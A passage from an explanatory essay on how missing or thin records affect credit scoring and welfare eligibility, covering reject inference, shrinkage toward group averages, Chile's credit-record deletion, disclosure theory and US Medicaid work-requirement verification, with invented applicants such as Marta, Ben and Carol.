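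### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Credit analysts have long tried to fill this gap with reject inference: estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the training data. The table applies the common methods to the urgent-loan example, in which the lender refused 960 people without files. Of these, 90 (9.4 per cent) would have defaulted.

| Method | Assumed default rate among the 960 | Rate the model learns for people without files |
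|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | None | 25% |
| Reweighting: each of the 40 borrowers stands for 25 applicants | 25% | 25% |
| Extrapolation: apply the model trained on the 40 | 25% | 25% |
| Parcelling: group people by predicted risk and raise the rate, here by half | 37.5% | 37% |
| Count every refusal as a default | 100% | 97% |
| Truth | 9.4% | 10% |

None of the methods gets closer to 10 per cent than ignoring the refused applicants, because each starts from either the 40 unusual borrowers or the assumption that refused people are worse risks. Extrapolation also makes the wrong figure look more reliable, because it appears to come from 1,000 cases instead of 40.

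*Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) reviewed such methods and concluded that the distribution of the rejected applicants cannot help without additional assumptions. The lender may know the age and income of all 960, but it can't work out from these alone who would have repaid. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) adds that the most relevant case in practice is when missingness depends on the outcome itself. Reject inference then relies entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test whether the chosen model is appropriate.

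More data about each applicant doesn't necessarily solve this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. One such correction, reweighting, gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. It can't do this for applicants without a file if the lender never approved any of them for an ordinary loan.

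A more ambitious method looks for a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on the lender's decision. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a 2013 analysis he had co-written that tried this method. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The 2013 analysis used the number of months at the current address, which had almost no effect on the bank's decisions. Bücker found that it had almost no connection with repayment either, with a test statistic of 0.33 where he wanted at least 10. The data could therefore hardly show how well the bank had told good applicants from bad ones. His rough 95 per cent range put a good applicant's odds of acceptance at between 1.6 and 630,000 times a bad applicant's.

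None of the bank's other characteristics would have worked, nor would any of the six that Bücker checked in LendingClub's 2014 data. He thinks this is unavoidable when a lender scores applicants on the same characteristics for the same outcome, because the lender will already have used any fact that predicts repayment well.

The German data also show how little a lender may know about new customers. The bank accepted 63.4 per cent of its existing customers but only 6.5 per cent of the 3,872 new ones. When Bücker reweighted the accepted borrowers to represent all applicants, one borrower had to represent 307 people. Leaving out the new customers reduced that number to 50, but those were the people whose outcomes the bank most needed to estimate.

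Reject inference sometimes helps. Kozodoi and his co-authors tested nine methods against Monedo's random sample, and four ranked above ignoring the refused applicants. Counting every refusal as a default ranked last. The best method, which Kozodoi's team had designed, reduced the share of bad loans among the applicants a lender would approve from 23.9 to 22.1 per cent. It assumes that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones, which is sensible for Monedo's applicants as a whole. But the assumption is false for the people without files in the example, and there the method would make the error larger.

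Outside evidence can replace some of the guessing about whether refused applicants would have repaid. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of US consumer credit, uses refused applicants' credit reports to measure whether they later defaulted on other loans. More than 90 per cent of the applicants in its sample had at least one loan on their report. The method works well for someone whom one lender refused and another accepted. It can't help with Marta, whose only other lender is her cousin, because a cousin's loan doesn't appear on a credit report.

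### Worse outcomes with another cause

Suppose the lender did have outcomes for everyone, and people without files really had defaulted more often. The difference might still be due entirely to something else, such as age. Say borrowers under 25 default 15 per cent of the time and older ones 8 per cent, whether or not they have a file. If 80 per cent of people without files are under 25, but only 20 per cent of people with files are, the default rates will be 13.6 per cent for those without files and 9.4 per cent for those with them. A model that doesn't include age will treat a missing file as a sign of risk, and a 50-year-old without one will lose points because most other people without files are young.

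The score may also cause some of the defaults it predicts, since a person with a lower score may pay more for credit or get less of it. Duarte and Fonseca (2026) measured this effect in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* using a US scoring rule that counts inquiries from several lenders about the same person as one if they fall within 14 days. A person whose next inquiry falls just after the 14 days has one more counted inquiry, and a score about five points lower, than a person with an otherwise similar credit report whose inquiry falls just before.

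Among people who already had negative entries on their reports, the extra inquiry raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13 per cent of the relationship between scores and default in this group is self-fulfilling. They found no effect among people with clean records. This only weakly supports the idea that low scores push people without files into default, because an empty file contains no negative entries. But a five-point drop is small compared with the 42 points an applicant can lose for a missing income on the MathWorks card, and a larger drop might have effects that a small one doesn't.

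They also found that a scoring company has a reason to limit self-fulfilling defaults if it wants accurate forecasts, but not if it only wants to separate defaulters from everyone else. In the second case, each default that a low score causes makes the score look better at separating the two groups. The Gini index that FICO reports measures this kind of separation.

### When a blank changes its meaning

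The default rate for people without files is an average over everyone who lacks one, for whatever reason. Say 80 per cent of last year's applicants without files were first-time borrowers, who default 15 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent were established cash traders, who default 5 per cent of the time. The average is 13 per cent. This year the lender opens a branch beside Marta's market, and traders make up 70 per cent of the applicants without files. The average risk falls to 8 per cent, but the model still predicts 13. Nobody's behaviour has changed, and the lender may not notice the error for a year or more, because loans take time to go bad.

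A new data supplier can have the same effect. Suppose the lender switches to a cheaper credit bureau that doesn't collect phone instalments. A thousand people whose only record was a paid-off phone now appear to have no file, and only 4 per cent of them would default. They join a thousand people who already had no file, 13 per cent of whom would default, so the combined rate is 8.5 per cent. The model still applies the old rate of 13 per cent to everyone without a file, so the phone buyers lose points because the lender switched bureaus.

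The old estimate can also become too favourable. If the new bureau holds records for cash traders, they leave the group without records, and only the first-time borrowers remain, 15 per cent of whom default.

Changes like these also make selective labels harder to correct. Kozodoi and his co-authors point out that a lender may lose access to facts it used in earlier decisions, because of new privacy rules or a different data provider. Its old approvals depended on information that the new model doesn't have. Even a field that is never blank can mean different things for different people. *Hidden Tails* notes that in LendingClub's files, the loan amount for a rejected applicant is the sum requested, while for a borrower it may be a smaller sum set by the credit department.

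A lender can watch for some of this by tracking the monthly share of blanks for each branch and data source. A sudden jump suggests that the old estimate no longer applies, but a steady share doesn't prove that the same kinds of people have blank records.

### Reading silence as the worst case

Marta may have a record, such as a mobile-money statement showing her takings, and decide to leave it out of her application. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that a lender should then assume the worst. Economists call this reasoning "unraveling". Milgrom's version is in *Good News and Bad News*, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the argument.

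Suppose five traders have weekly takings of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. Each has a statement that proves the amount and can show it for free. The lender knows all this, but not which trader takes which amount. If nobody shows a statement, the lender assumes the average, 300. That is too low for the traders who take 400 and 500, so they show theirs. The average for the remaining traders is now 200, so the trader who takes 300 shows a statement too. That lowers the average to 150, and the trader who takes 200 does the same. Only the trader who takes 100 has no reason to show a statement, so the lender can safely assume that anyone who doesn't show one takes 100.

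A setting such as MinPoints, which gives a blank the lowest points on the card, applies the same conclusion to every missing record. The argument supports it only if everyone has a record to show. Add five traders with the same range of takings who keep no accounts at all, and suppose the lender can't tell them apart from traders who are hiding something. The traders with 300 or more still show their statements. Those with 100 and 200 now stay silent, because they can pass for people without accounts. The average for the seven silent traders is

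(100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500 + 100 + 200) ÷ 7 = 257

Nobody gains by switching at that figure, because the trader with 300 still does better by showing a statement and the trader with 200 still does better by hiding it. A lender that assumed 100 for every silent trader would guess far too low on average, and most of the people it misjudged would have had nothing to hide.

Even when the lender gets the average right, the traders without accounts lose, because they take 300 a week on average and the lender treats them as taking 257. The two traders hiding low takings gain, in total, exactly what these five lose. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the same problem for sellers who can't prove that they have no information about their own products. Sellers with sufficiently bad news can imitate them by keeping quiet. *Disclosure when the Market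 is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) reaches a similar result for company managers, some of whom disclose while others don't. If Marta's lender could verify which traders had no account, it could treat them as taking 300 and assume the worst only about the others.

The argument also depends on people reasoning through every step, and in experiments many don't. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, summarise earlier laboratory work in which people who could disclose a single fact often withheld bad news, and those judging them were too optimistic about what was withheld. In their own experiment, people disclosed more unfavourable information when they had two facts to reveal instead of one. So human judges tend to be more lenient about silence than the theory implies they should be, whereas a lender that selects MinPoints is as harsh as the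 theory allows, even towards people the theory doesn't cover.

### Records deleted by law

If missing records cause trouble because other people have them, a government could forbid lenders or employers to see anyone's record. Several countries have hidden or deleted records on a large scale, usually to help people with bad records.

In February 2012, a new law in Chile forced credit bureaus to stop reporting a person's defaults if they totalled less than 2.5 million pesos (about 5,000 US dollars) at the end of 2011. The law covered 2.8 million people, or 21 per cent of adults. In the bureaus' data, they now looked the same as people who had no defaults, so the absence of a default suddenly meant something different. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through their regulator, but not unpaid debts to shops or utilities. The law deleted old defaults only once, and bureaus continued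 to report new ones.

*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2021) used monthly data on all of Chile's bank borrowers to study a law that removed records from the credit bureau. The researchers trained two sets of models to predict default, one with the bureau's records and one without. The difference between the two predictions showed whose estimated risk would rise or fall once the records were gone. They then compared how these people's borrowing changed after the law with how it changed for borrowers whose predictions barely moved.

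| Change in predicted default without the records | Share of borrowers | Average change in prediction | Change in new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by 15% or more | 53% | +22% | −6.4% |
| Changed by less than 15% | 32% | Near zero | Comparison group |
| Fell by 15% or more | 16% | −29% | +11.8% |

People whose estimated risk fell, mostly those with defaults, borrowed more. But a larger group, mostly people without defaults, had their estimated risk rise and borrowed less, so total borrowing fell by 3.5 per cent, or about 40 million dollars over six months. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26 per cent, while rates on large loans didn't change.

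Among people with clean records, the losses fell mainly on poorer people who borrowed small amounts and who, apart from never having defaulted, resembled the people whose defaults had disappeared. Banks could no longer tell the two groups apart, so they could only judge these borrowers by the average for similar people. Marta is in much the same position. She has always repaid her cousin, but lenders can't see that, so they judge her together with everyone else who has an empty file.

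The results assume that borrowing in all three groups would have followed the same trend without the law, and that the law did not affect the comparison group. Liberman and colleagues tested both assumptions. They found that borrowing in the groups had moved in parallel during the year before the law, and that within the comparison group, people just below the 2.5 million peso limit borrowed no differently after the law from people just above it. The study covers only people who already had bank debt, so it doesn't show what happened to people like Marta who had never dealt with a bank. It also leaves out benefits outside the credit market, such as a better chance of finding work.

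In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, said that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help". The law was meant to help people whose defaults it deleted, and they did borrow more. It hurt similar people who had no defaults to delete.

The United States removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports in 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that a year later, people who had such a record removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6 per cent. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from parts of the market where such records had been common to parts where they had been rare.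 Lenders again seem to have used a group average in place of the missing information.

Evaluators who lack information about a person may judge them by their group, which can be a race or a sex. When Liberman and his co-authors simulated a ban on using gender in Chilean credit models, predicted default rose disproportionately for women. They cite a close parallel in Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr's field experiment on US "ban the box" rules, which forbid employers to ask about criminal records on the application form. Employers called back fewer Black applicants once they could no longer ask. An employer who can't see individual records may assume that a Black applicant is more likely to have one, which hurts Black applicants who have none.

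Some US states also restrict employers' use of credit reports. An employer who isn't allowed to check an applicant's credit still has to choose between candidates, and might rely more on race, neighbourhood or an unbroken work history. A rule meant to help people with poor credit could then make it harder for someone like Marta, who has six years missing from her CV, to get hired.

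## Why weak evidence hurts some people and helps others

After Chile's law hid small defaults, banks judged many people with clean records by the average for similar borrowers. A thin file has a similar but milder effect, because a good estimate relies more on the average when the evidence is weak. Even a lender that deducts nothing for blanks and knows exactly how often each kind of applicant defaults can turn down a reliable person because her file is thin.

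### The pull towards the average

Suppose every applicant has a true quality, on the same scale as a credit score, that determines their chance of repaying. Across all applicants, it has mean m and variance v (the average squared distance from the mean). The lender can't observe true quality and has only s, a figure based on the applicant's records that equals true quality plus random noise with mean zero and variance n. The noise variance n is small for a file with twenty years of accounts and large for a file with one new card.

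The best estimate lies between the records and the mean:

estimate = m + r(s − m)

The weight r has to balance two kinds of mistake. A low r ignores real differences between people, which adds (1 − r)²v to the average squared error. A high r lets in more noise, which adds r²n. The sum is smallest when

r = v ÷ (v + n)

The value r is the share of the variation in the records that reflects real differences between people. It is 1 when the records contain no noise, so the lender can use them without adjustment, and 0 when there are no records, so the estimate is the mean. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean shrinkage. A lender doesn't have to program the formula into its software, because a model trained to minimize its prediction errors learns something close to it.

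Ana and Ben are two invented applicants to a lender whose applicants' quality has a mean of 600 and a variance of 3,600. Ana has a long file with a noise variance of 400, so her r is 3,600 ÷ 4,000 = 0.9. Ben has a thin file with a noise variance of 5,400, so his r is 3,600 ÷ 9,000 = 0.4. Both files indicate a quality of 680. The lender estimates Ana at 600 + 0.9 × 80 = 672 and Ben at 600 + 0.4 × 80 = 632. Its cut-off is 640, so it accepts Ana and refuses Ben.

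Now suppose both sets of records point to 550 and the cut-off is 570. Ana's estimate is 555, but Ben's is 580 because the bad evidence in his thin file counts for less. The lender therefore refuses Ana and accepts Ben.

Weak evidence makes approval harder when the cut-off is above the average and easier when it is below. To pass a cut-off of c, a person's records must indicate a quality of at least m + (c − m) ÷ r, where m is the average and r is smaller when the evidence is weaker. A smaller r moves that figure further from the average. The table assumes that quality and noise both follow a bell curve.

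| Cut-off | Long file: records must point to | Thin file: records must point to | Long files approved | Thin files approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 644 | 700 | 24% | 15% |
| 570 | 567 | 525 | 70% | 79% |

Marta has no file, so this lender would estimate her score at 600 however well she had repaid her cousin. She would be rejected if the cutoff were 640 but accepted if it were 570. Estimating people as closer to the average can also make a welfare formula overestimate the incomes of the poorest households, as happened in Kenya.

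The result also depends on whose average the lender uses. If people with thin files have a mean quality of 560, the lender should pull Ben towards 560 instead of 600. Records pointing to 680 then give him 608, and records pointing to 550 give him 556, so he fails both cut-offs. These scores are accurate on average if 560 is the true mean. But a lender that has approved only a few unusual people with thin files may have the wrong mean, and the less evidence there is about Ben, the more that mistake distorts his score.

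### Caution about uncertainty

Some lenders may also want a margin of safety. After shrinkage, the remaining error has a variance of v(1 − r). The square root of this variance, the standard deviation, measures the typical size of the error and is 19 points for Ana and 46 for Ben. Suppose both have average records, so the lender estimates each at 600, but it subtracts one standard deviation before comparing them with the cut-off of 570. Ana gets 581 and passes, while Ben gets 554 and fails, although both would have passed with shrinkage alone. Subtracting this margin puts a thin file at a disadvantage at any cut-off.

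A small deduction can be justified because default risk rises more when the true score is below the estimate than it falls when the true score is above it by the same amount. On a scale where the odds of repayment are even at 450 and double every 50 points, a person at exactly 600 has an 11.1 per cent chance of default. If half of the people like Ben are really at 554 and half at 646, their average chance of default is 12.7 per cent, the same as for someone at about 589. The uncertainty therefore justifies taking off 11 points rather than 46. A lender with thousands of loans has little reason to deduct more if its errors about different borrowers are unrelated and mostly cancel out.

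Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, describe a related problem called uncertainty bias. It arises only when the training data contain few members of a group and the algorithm favours predictions made with high confidence. They simulated datasets of 500 people, white and non-white, in which everyone had a 95 per cent chance of repaying a loan. A logistic regression estimated each group's repayment rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The lender approved people only if the lower end of their group's interval was above 90 per cent. It approved every white applicant, but it refused all the non-white applicants whenever they made up less than 30 per cent of the population.

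Under the standard formula, the interval's lower end is further down for a smaller group, even when the repayment rate is the same. It is 88.5 per cent if 95 of 100 non-white borrowers repay, and 92.4 per cent if 380 of 400 white borrowers do. A group needs roughly 150 people to pass, which is 30 per cent of 500 but 3 per cent of 5,000. The 30 per cent threshold therefore comes from the dataset's small size, and a large national lender would have this trouble only with quite rare combinations of traits.

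The simulation shows what such a rule would do, but it isn't evidence that lenders use one. It also deals with uncertainty about a group's average, not about an individual like Ben. Lending to more people like him would establish the group's repayment rate, but his own file would still be thin. Goodman and Flaxman add that a small initial bias against a group grows if the algorithm keeps collecting examples mainly from the better-represented group.

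### Noise in US mortgage lending

*How Costly is Noise?*, by the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, is the most detailed attempt to measure how weak evidence affects real lending. They linked TransUnion credit reports on 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, with property deeds, data on lenders and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and put all minorities in one group. They used the credit bureau's income estimates and classed the bottom 25% of applicants as low-income. They counted an inquiry from a mortgage lender as an application, and treated the application as refused if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters, though some of these applicants had presumably changed their minds.

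Blattner and Nelson first tested how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, separated people who later fell at least 90 days behind on another loan from people who didn't. Their main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who didn't fall behind has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

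They then modeled a mortgage lender that has two pieces of evidence about each applicant: the credit score, and everything else it knows, such as the size of the deposit. The model weights each piece by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and adds the group's average, weighted in the same way. With only one piece of evidence, this reduces to the shrinkage formula.

To estimate the noise, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky borrowers were if they had only just qualified. These borrowers are much riskier than a lender's average borrower when the lender has good evidence and so ranks people well, but only slightly riskier when its evidence is poor. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, US regulators regularly examine banks on their lending in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an exam. If an approaching exam led to ten extra loans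 and three extra defaults, the borrowers who had only just qualified would have a default rate of 30 per cent.

The actual rates at the margin were 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others. These similar rates give no sign that lenders required borrowers in one group to be safer than those in the other. But the noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, which makes its variance nearly five times as large. If r were 0.8 for non-minority applicants and true quality varied equally in both groups, r would be only about 0.45 for minority applicants.

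In the model, lenders approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants and just over half of the others. When Blattner and Nelson made the scores equally precise for both groups, approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of this gain came from fewer mistaken refusals, in which a lender turns down someone it would have approved with full information. The gap in misallocation, which counts both mistaken refusals and approvals, also shrank by about half. These results fit the rule about cut-offs. A lender that approves only 35 per cent of a group has a cut-off above that group's average, where noise harms applicants most.

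Approvals rose much less for low-income applicants, by 0.8 points, partly because better evidence also identified people whom lenders should have refused. The estimates for this group are also less certain, because the exams had a statistically weaker effect on lending to them. The headline figure of one half applies to approvals of minority applicants, not low-income applicants.

All these gains come from a simulation, and nobody has observed a reform that made scores equally precise. The model leaves out interest rates and assumes perfect competition between lenders. It also assumes that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is, although they are not allowed to use race to judge this and would have to rely on the applicant's file. When the model's lender had only credit scores to go on, the gap in mistaken refusals widened, so the other information mortgage lenders collect already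 seems to make up for some of the noise.

### The files or the algorithm

Credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants, and a better-fitted formula would not have solved the problem. The law forbids separate formulas by race, and minorities are a small part of the training data, so a single formula might mostly fit the majority. Blattner and Nelson tested whether this explained the gap by training their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants. They used logistic regression and two tree-based methods, with up to 219 facts from each credit report. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight in training narrowed the gap much.

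The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. It was also 0.72 for people with a serious past default and 0.82 for people without one. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. The mix of file types explained 46 per cent of the accuracy gap for minority applicants, or 0.025 of 0.054, and between 46 and 53 per cent across the comparisons by race and income. Thin files alone must explain less than that, because the nine types also reflect past defaults and kinds of loan.

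The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past default, and adding data on payday loans did not reduce it. A June 2021 revision of *How Costly is Noise?* attributes this part to "irreducible error", which no credit report could remove. For example, a person with an unstable income may miss a payment because of a layoff that could not be predicted from the file. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and according to the revision, other data, such as bank account records, might help.

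Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), an article based on an interview with Blattner, adds that one old late payment can do outsized damage in a thin file. This might happen through one of the most influential inputs in the study's own models, the percentage of a person's accounts that were ever late. Ben has one late account out of two, or 50 per cent, while Ana has one out of twenty, or 5 per cent. Shrinkage would treat Ben's 50 per cent as weak evidence, but a simple scorecard that uses the raw percentage would not. In that case the formula is partly responsible for the damage, and a model that also considers the number of accounts could do better.

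Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that their machine-learning model was more accurate than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled low-quality data better. Blattner and Nelson asked whether a different model would close the gap between groups. Both findings can be true, since a new model can be more accurate for everyone and still be least accurate for people with thin files. But Blattner and Nelson's own models performed only about as well as the commercial score, so the two studies disagree about how much a better algorithm can improve accuracy using the same files.

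### How refusals keep files thin

A loan adds to the evidence about the borrower. Suppose Ben's noise variance of 5,400 comes from a single year of reported payments, and that each further year is equally noisy but has unrelated errors. A second year would halve the variance to 2,700 and raise r to 3,600 ÷ 6,300 = 0.57. If his records still pointed to 680, his estimate would rise from 632 to 646, and he would pass the cut-off of 640. But if every lender has the same cut-off, he can't get a loan that would give him that second year of payments. Rent or bank records could supply the evidence without a loan.

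If Ben had first applied to the lender with a cut-off of 570, he would have got a loan and built up his file there. So two equally reliable people can end up with very different files because of where they first applied. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", hysteresis being an effect that outlasts its cause. They infer the cycle from their results rather than by following people from a refusal to a later thin file.

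Long-run data show that scores persist. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, sorted people in their twenties into five equal groups by their 2008 scores. The average gap between the second and fourth groups was 134 points in 2008 and still 122 in 2020. The cycle could explain this persistence, but so could lasting differences in repayment.

### Noise, bias and penalties

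Noise, bias and a penalty for missing records can all lead to the same refusal, but they are different things:

- **Noise** is random error in either direction. A phone company wrongly reports that Ben paid late, while another borrower's bad year never reaches the bureau. One looks worse than he is and the other looks better.
- **Bias** is an error in the same direction for a whole group. If a bureau records phone bills only when customers fail to pay, people whose main record is a phone bill will tend to look riskier than they are. Ten more years of such data won't correct that.
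- **A penalty for missing records** can occur without either. If Marta's true quality is 680 and a lender estimates her at 600 because she has no file, a refusal at 640 is a penalty, even if 600 is the correct average for people without files and nobody deducted a point.

Blattner and Nelson mainly measured noise, while Bakker's team looked for bias. The team used credit, census and tax records on more than 25 million people, most of whom had stated their race on census forms. It found little difference between races in who had a credit file or how many accounts the file held. By age 30, 94 per cent of Black Americans had a file, slightly more than the 91 per cent for everyone. Black 30-year-olds averaged 10 accounts and white 30-year-olds averaged 11. Yet in 2020 the average credit score was 621 for Black Americans and 719 for white Americans.

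Late payments statistically explained 65 per cent of this gap in average scores, after the researchers allowed for the age and type of people's first accounts and for cards shared with family. Many of the debts were unpaid phone, television and power bills. Missing records therefore can't explain most of the gap. Missing records may still matter for mortgages, since Blattner and Nelson found many more thin files among minority applicants than among others.

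In the newer data, scores also understate the average difference in later repayment between Black and white borrowers. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, the share who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years was 61 per cent for Black borrowers and 47 per cent for white borrowers. Bakker and colleagues call this calibration bias, and on average it favours Black borrowers. They note that VantageScore's own researchers found no such bias in 2022, and attribute the difference to that study's use of postal codes to guess race. Blattner and Nelson also had to guess race, but they used names and small census areas, which is more accurate.

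Noise can make people with the same score differ in average quality by group, even when the scores are unbiased. Suppose one group has a mean quality of 700, another has a mean of 620, and the score's reliability, r, is 0.8 in both. For a person with a score of 650, the best estimate is 660 in the first group and 644 in the second. Blattner and Nelson found different default rates at the same score in their 2021 sample, and used simulations to show that noise alone could cause them. Bakker's team cites a 2024 version of that study as finding no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. The team doesn't reconcile the two results, but mortgage applicants have better credit than the population as a whole, which may explain the difference.

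A score can be too high for a group on average and still too low for its most reliable members. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an article on the linked data, reports that Black and Hispanic consumers with perfect repayment records before and after the score was taken had lower scores than white consumers with similar records. According to Bakker's team, using race to help predict later repayment would widen the gap between Black and white scores from about 100 points to 130. That would make the averages more accurate, but it would lower the relative scores of Black borrowers who always pay on time. These borrowers would benefit from more precise evidence about each person.

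## Welfare: when the claimant must supply the record the state lacks

A lender that knows nothing about Marta can still estimate her score, if only by giving her the average. Some welfare agencies estimate incomes in a similar way, but many instead set conditions, such as having worked 80 hours in a month, and require claimants to prove that they meet them. A claimant who worked the hours but can't prove it gets no benefit, just as if she had not worked.

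The burden of proof determines who loses when there is no evidence either way. A welfare agency can bear that burden itself or place it on the claimant.

### Two defaults for the same blank

Suppose an agency searches its databases and finds no record of work for 1,000 claimants. In fact 800 of them meet the work condition and 200 don't.

If the agency treats people as eligible until shown otherwise, it keeps paying all 1,000, including the 200 who don't qualify. If it treats people as ineligible until they prove otherwise, it asks all 1,000 for proof. Say half of the 800 who qualify manage to send it. The agency then pays nobody wrongly, provided the proof is genuine, but it makes 400 exclusion errors, meaning it drops 400 people who qualify.

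More generally, let p be the share of these unmatched people who qualify, and r the share of those who succeed in proving it. The lenient default wrongly pays a share 1 − p, and the strict default wrongly drops a share p(1 − r). The strict default makes fewer mistakes only if

p(1 − r) < 1 − p

With p at 0.8, more than three quarters of the qualified people would have to succeed in proving that they qualify. An agency might also reasonably prefer the default that produces more mistakes in total, because a wrong payment costs public money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without her treatment.

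### A cash-paid cleaner at renewal

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is about to apply the strict default to a large group. A 2025 law requires adults aged 19 to 64 to work or do a similar activity to be covered if they qualify through the programme's expansion to people with incomes up to 133 per cent of the poverty line. The expansion group included about 20 million people in 2025, some of whom are exempt.

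The law's starting date is 1 January 2027, but on 13 November the federal government gave states until July 2027 to begin dropping people, according to *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026). States have until 11 December to decide whether to start in January anyway. A federal judge had already rejected an attempt by 25 states to block the rules, according to Becker's *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. Democrats, who won majorities in Congress in November, plan to repeal the changes, though NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) notes that President Trump could veto a repeal.

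Carol, an invented house cleaner, is 52 and healthy, and lives alone. She works about 22 hours a week for five households, or about 95 hours a month, and they pay her $15 an hour in cash. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, sets out the detailed requirements in *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). To keep her cover, Carol needs either 80 hours of work in a month or an income of at least 80 times the federal minimum wage of $7.25, which is $580. She passes both tests. The rule counts self-employment, work in exchange for goods or free rent, and some unpaid work, so it doesn't matter that she has no employer.

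Her state has to renew her cover every six months and decides how many of those months she must account for, with a minimum of one. Before asking her for anything, it must check the information it can already obtain, such as wage records, payroll data, food-aid files, college enrolment and the past year's medical claims. These might show that she is exempt, for example because she is seriously ill or has a child of 13 or under, or that she has worked, studied or earned enough. The state finds nothing that shows either. If it had found $650 of income for one month, it could have renewed her cover without contacting her.

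Medicaid has an upper income limit, and Carol's empty wage record suggests that she is below it. But the same record doesn't show an income above $580, which would indicate that she works enough to keep her coverage.

The state therefore sends her a notice of noncompliance, which must explain how she can show that she meets the requirement or is exempt. She has 30 calendar days to reply online, by phone, by post or in person. CMS gives pay stubs, class schedules and letters from volunteer organisations as examples of proof. Carol has only a diary of appointments and some text messages from customers.

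The evidence she can use instead depends on the year and the state. Until the end of 2027, a state may accept her own statement or require documents. From 1 January 2028, it must generally ask for documents if they are "reasonably available". If they aren't, it must accept other information, and each state decides what is sufficient. CMS's example of someone unlikely to have documents is a person who lives with and cares for disabled parents. A state could treat Carol the same way, or it could decide that letters from her customers were reasonably available and drop her for not sending any.

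If she misses the deadline or the state rejects her evidence, she gets at least ten days' warning before her cover ends and can ask for a hearing. She can also reapply at any time. She would have to account for the month before her application, or up to three consecutive months if the state requires it, and the databases would still contain nothing about her.

Carol would be better off if even part of her work left a record. Suppose one customer were a small firm that paid her $290 a month through its payroll. A state that didn't know her hours could divide that amount by $7.25 and credit her with 40 hours, leaving her only 40 more to prove.

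All of this is data matching by fixed rules. The software searches several databases for Carol and checks whether she reaches 80 hours or $580. It doesn't use weights learned from past claimants or estimate how likely she is to have worked. This makes the decision easy to explain, but more training data or a better algorithm wouldn't help Carol, who needs a different rule or a different record.

### What payroll databases cover and miss

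*Got Your (Work) Number* (Hartly, 2025), a paper for the advocacy organisation National Health Law Program, counts the data sources that states list in their Medicaid verification plans. The table shows the main sources for renewals and what each would contain about Carol.

| Source | States using it at renewal | How current | What it would show about Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| State wage agency | 42 | Updated quarterly | Nothing, because no employer reports her |
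| The Work Number | 39 | Up to 2–4 weeks behind | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Food-aid and cash-aid files | 33 | Depends on her last report | Her earnings, if she gets such aid and declared them |
| Federal tax data | 27 | Up to 18 months behind | Her earnings, if she declared them |

The Work Number, a commercial database owned by the credit bureau Equifax, contains payroll data from employers that choose to take part. Almost all employers must report wages to their state every quarter, so the state's records are more complete but less up to date. Neither source is likely to include gig workers and other contractors, who are not legally employees of the companies that pay them.

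Delays can also make reported work appear missing. Hartly describes a person with irregular shifts who reaches 80 hours only in the last week of the month. If the state checks at the start of the next month, the final shifts may not be in the database yet. She will then get a notice even though she has met the requirement and her employer reports every hour.

The Work Number contains false records as well as gaps. In a 2024 lawsuit, a Virginia homemaker whose identity had been stolen said that her report showed her working in Alabama and Florida at the same time, and that she lost her food aid as a result. Hartly's evidence comes from lawsuits and consumer complaints, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. Hartly says few people have questioned the accuracy of the state and federal sources, whose main weakness is that their data is old.

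Under CMS's definition, volunteering counts as community service only if a public or non-profit organisation runs it and keeps track of the dates and hours. If Carol helped an elderly neighbour with her garden every day, that would not count, because no organisation is involved.

### Nebraska's first figures

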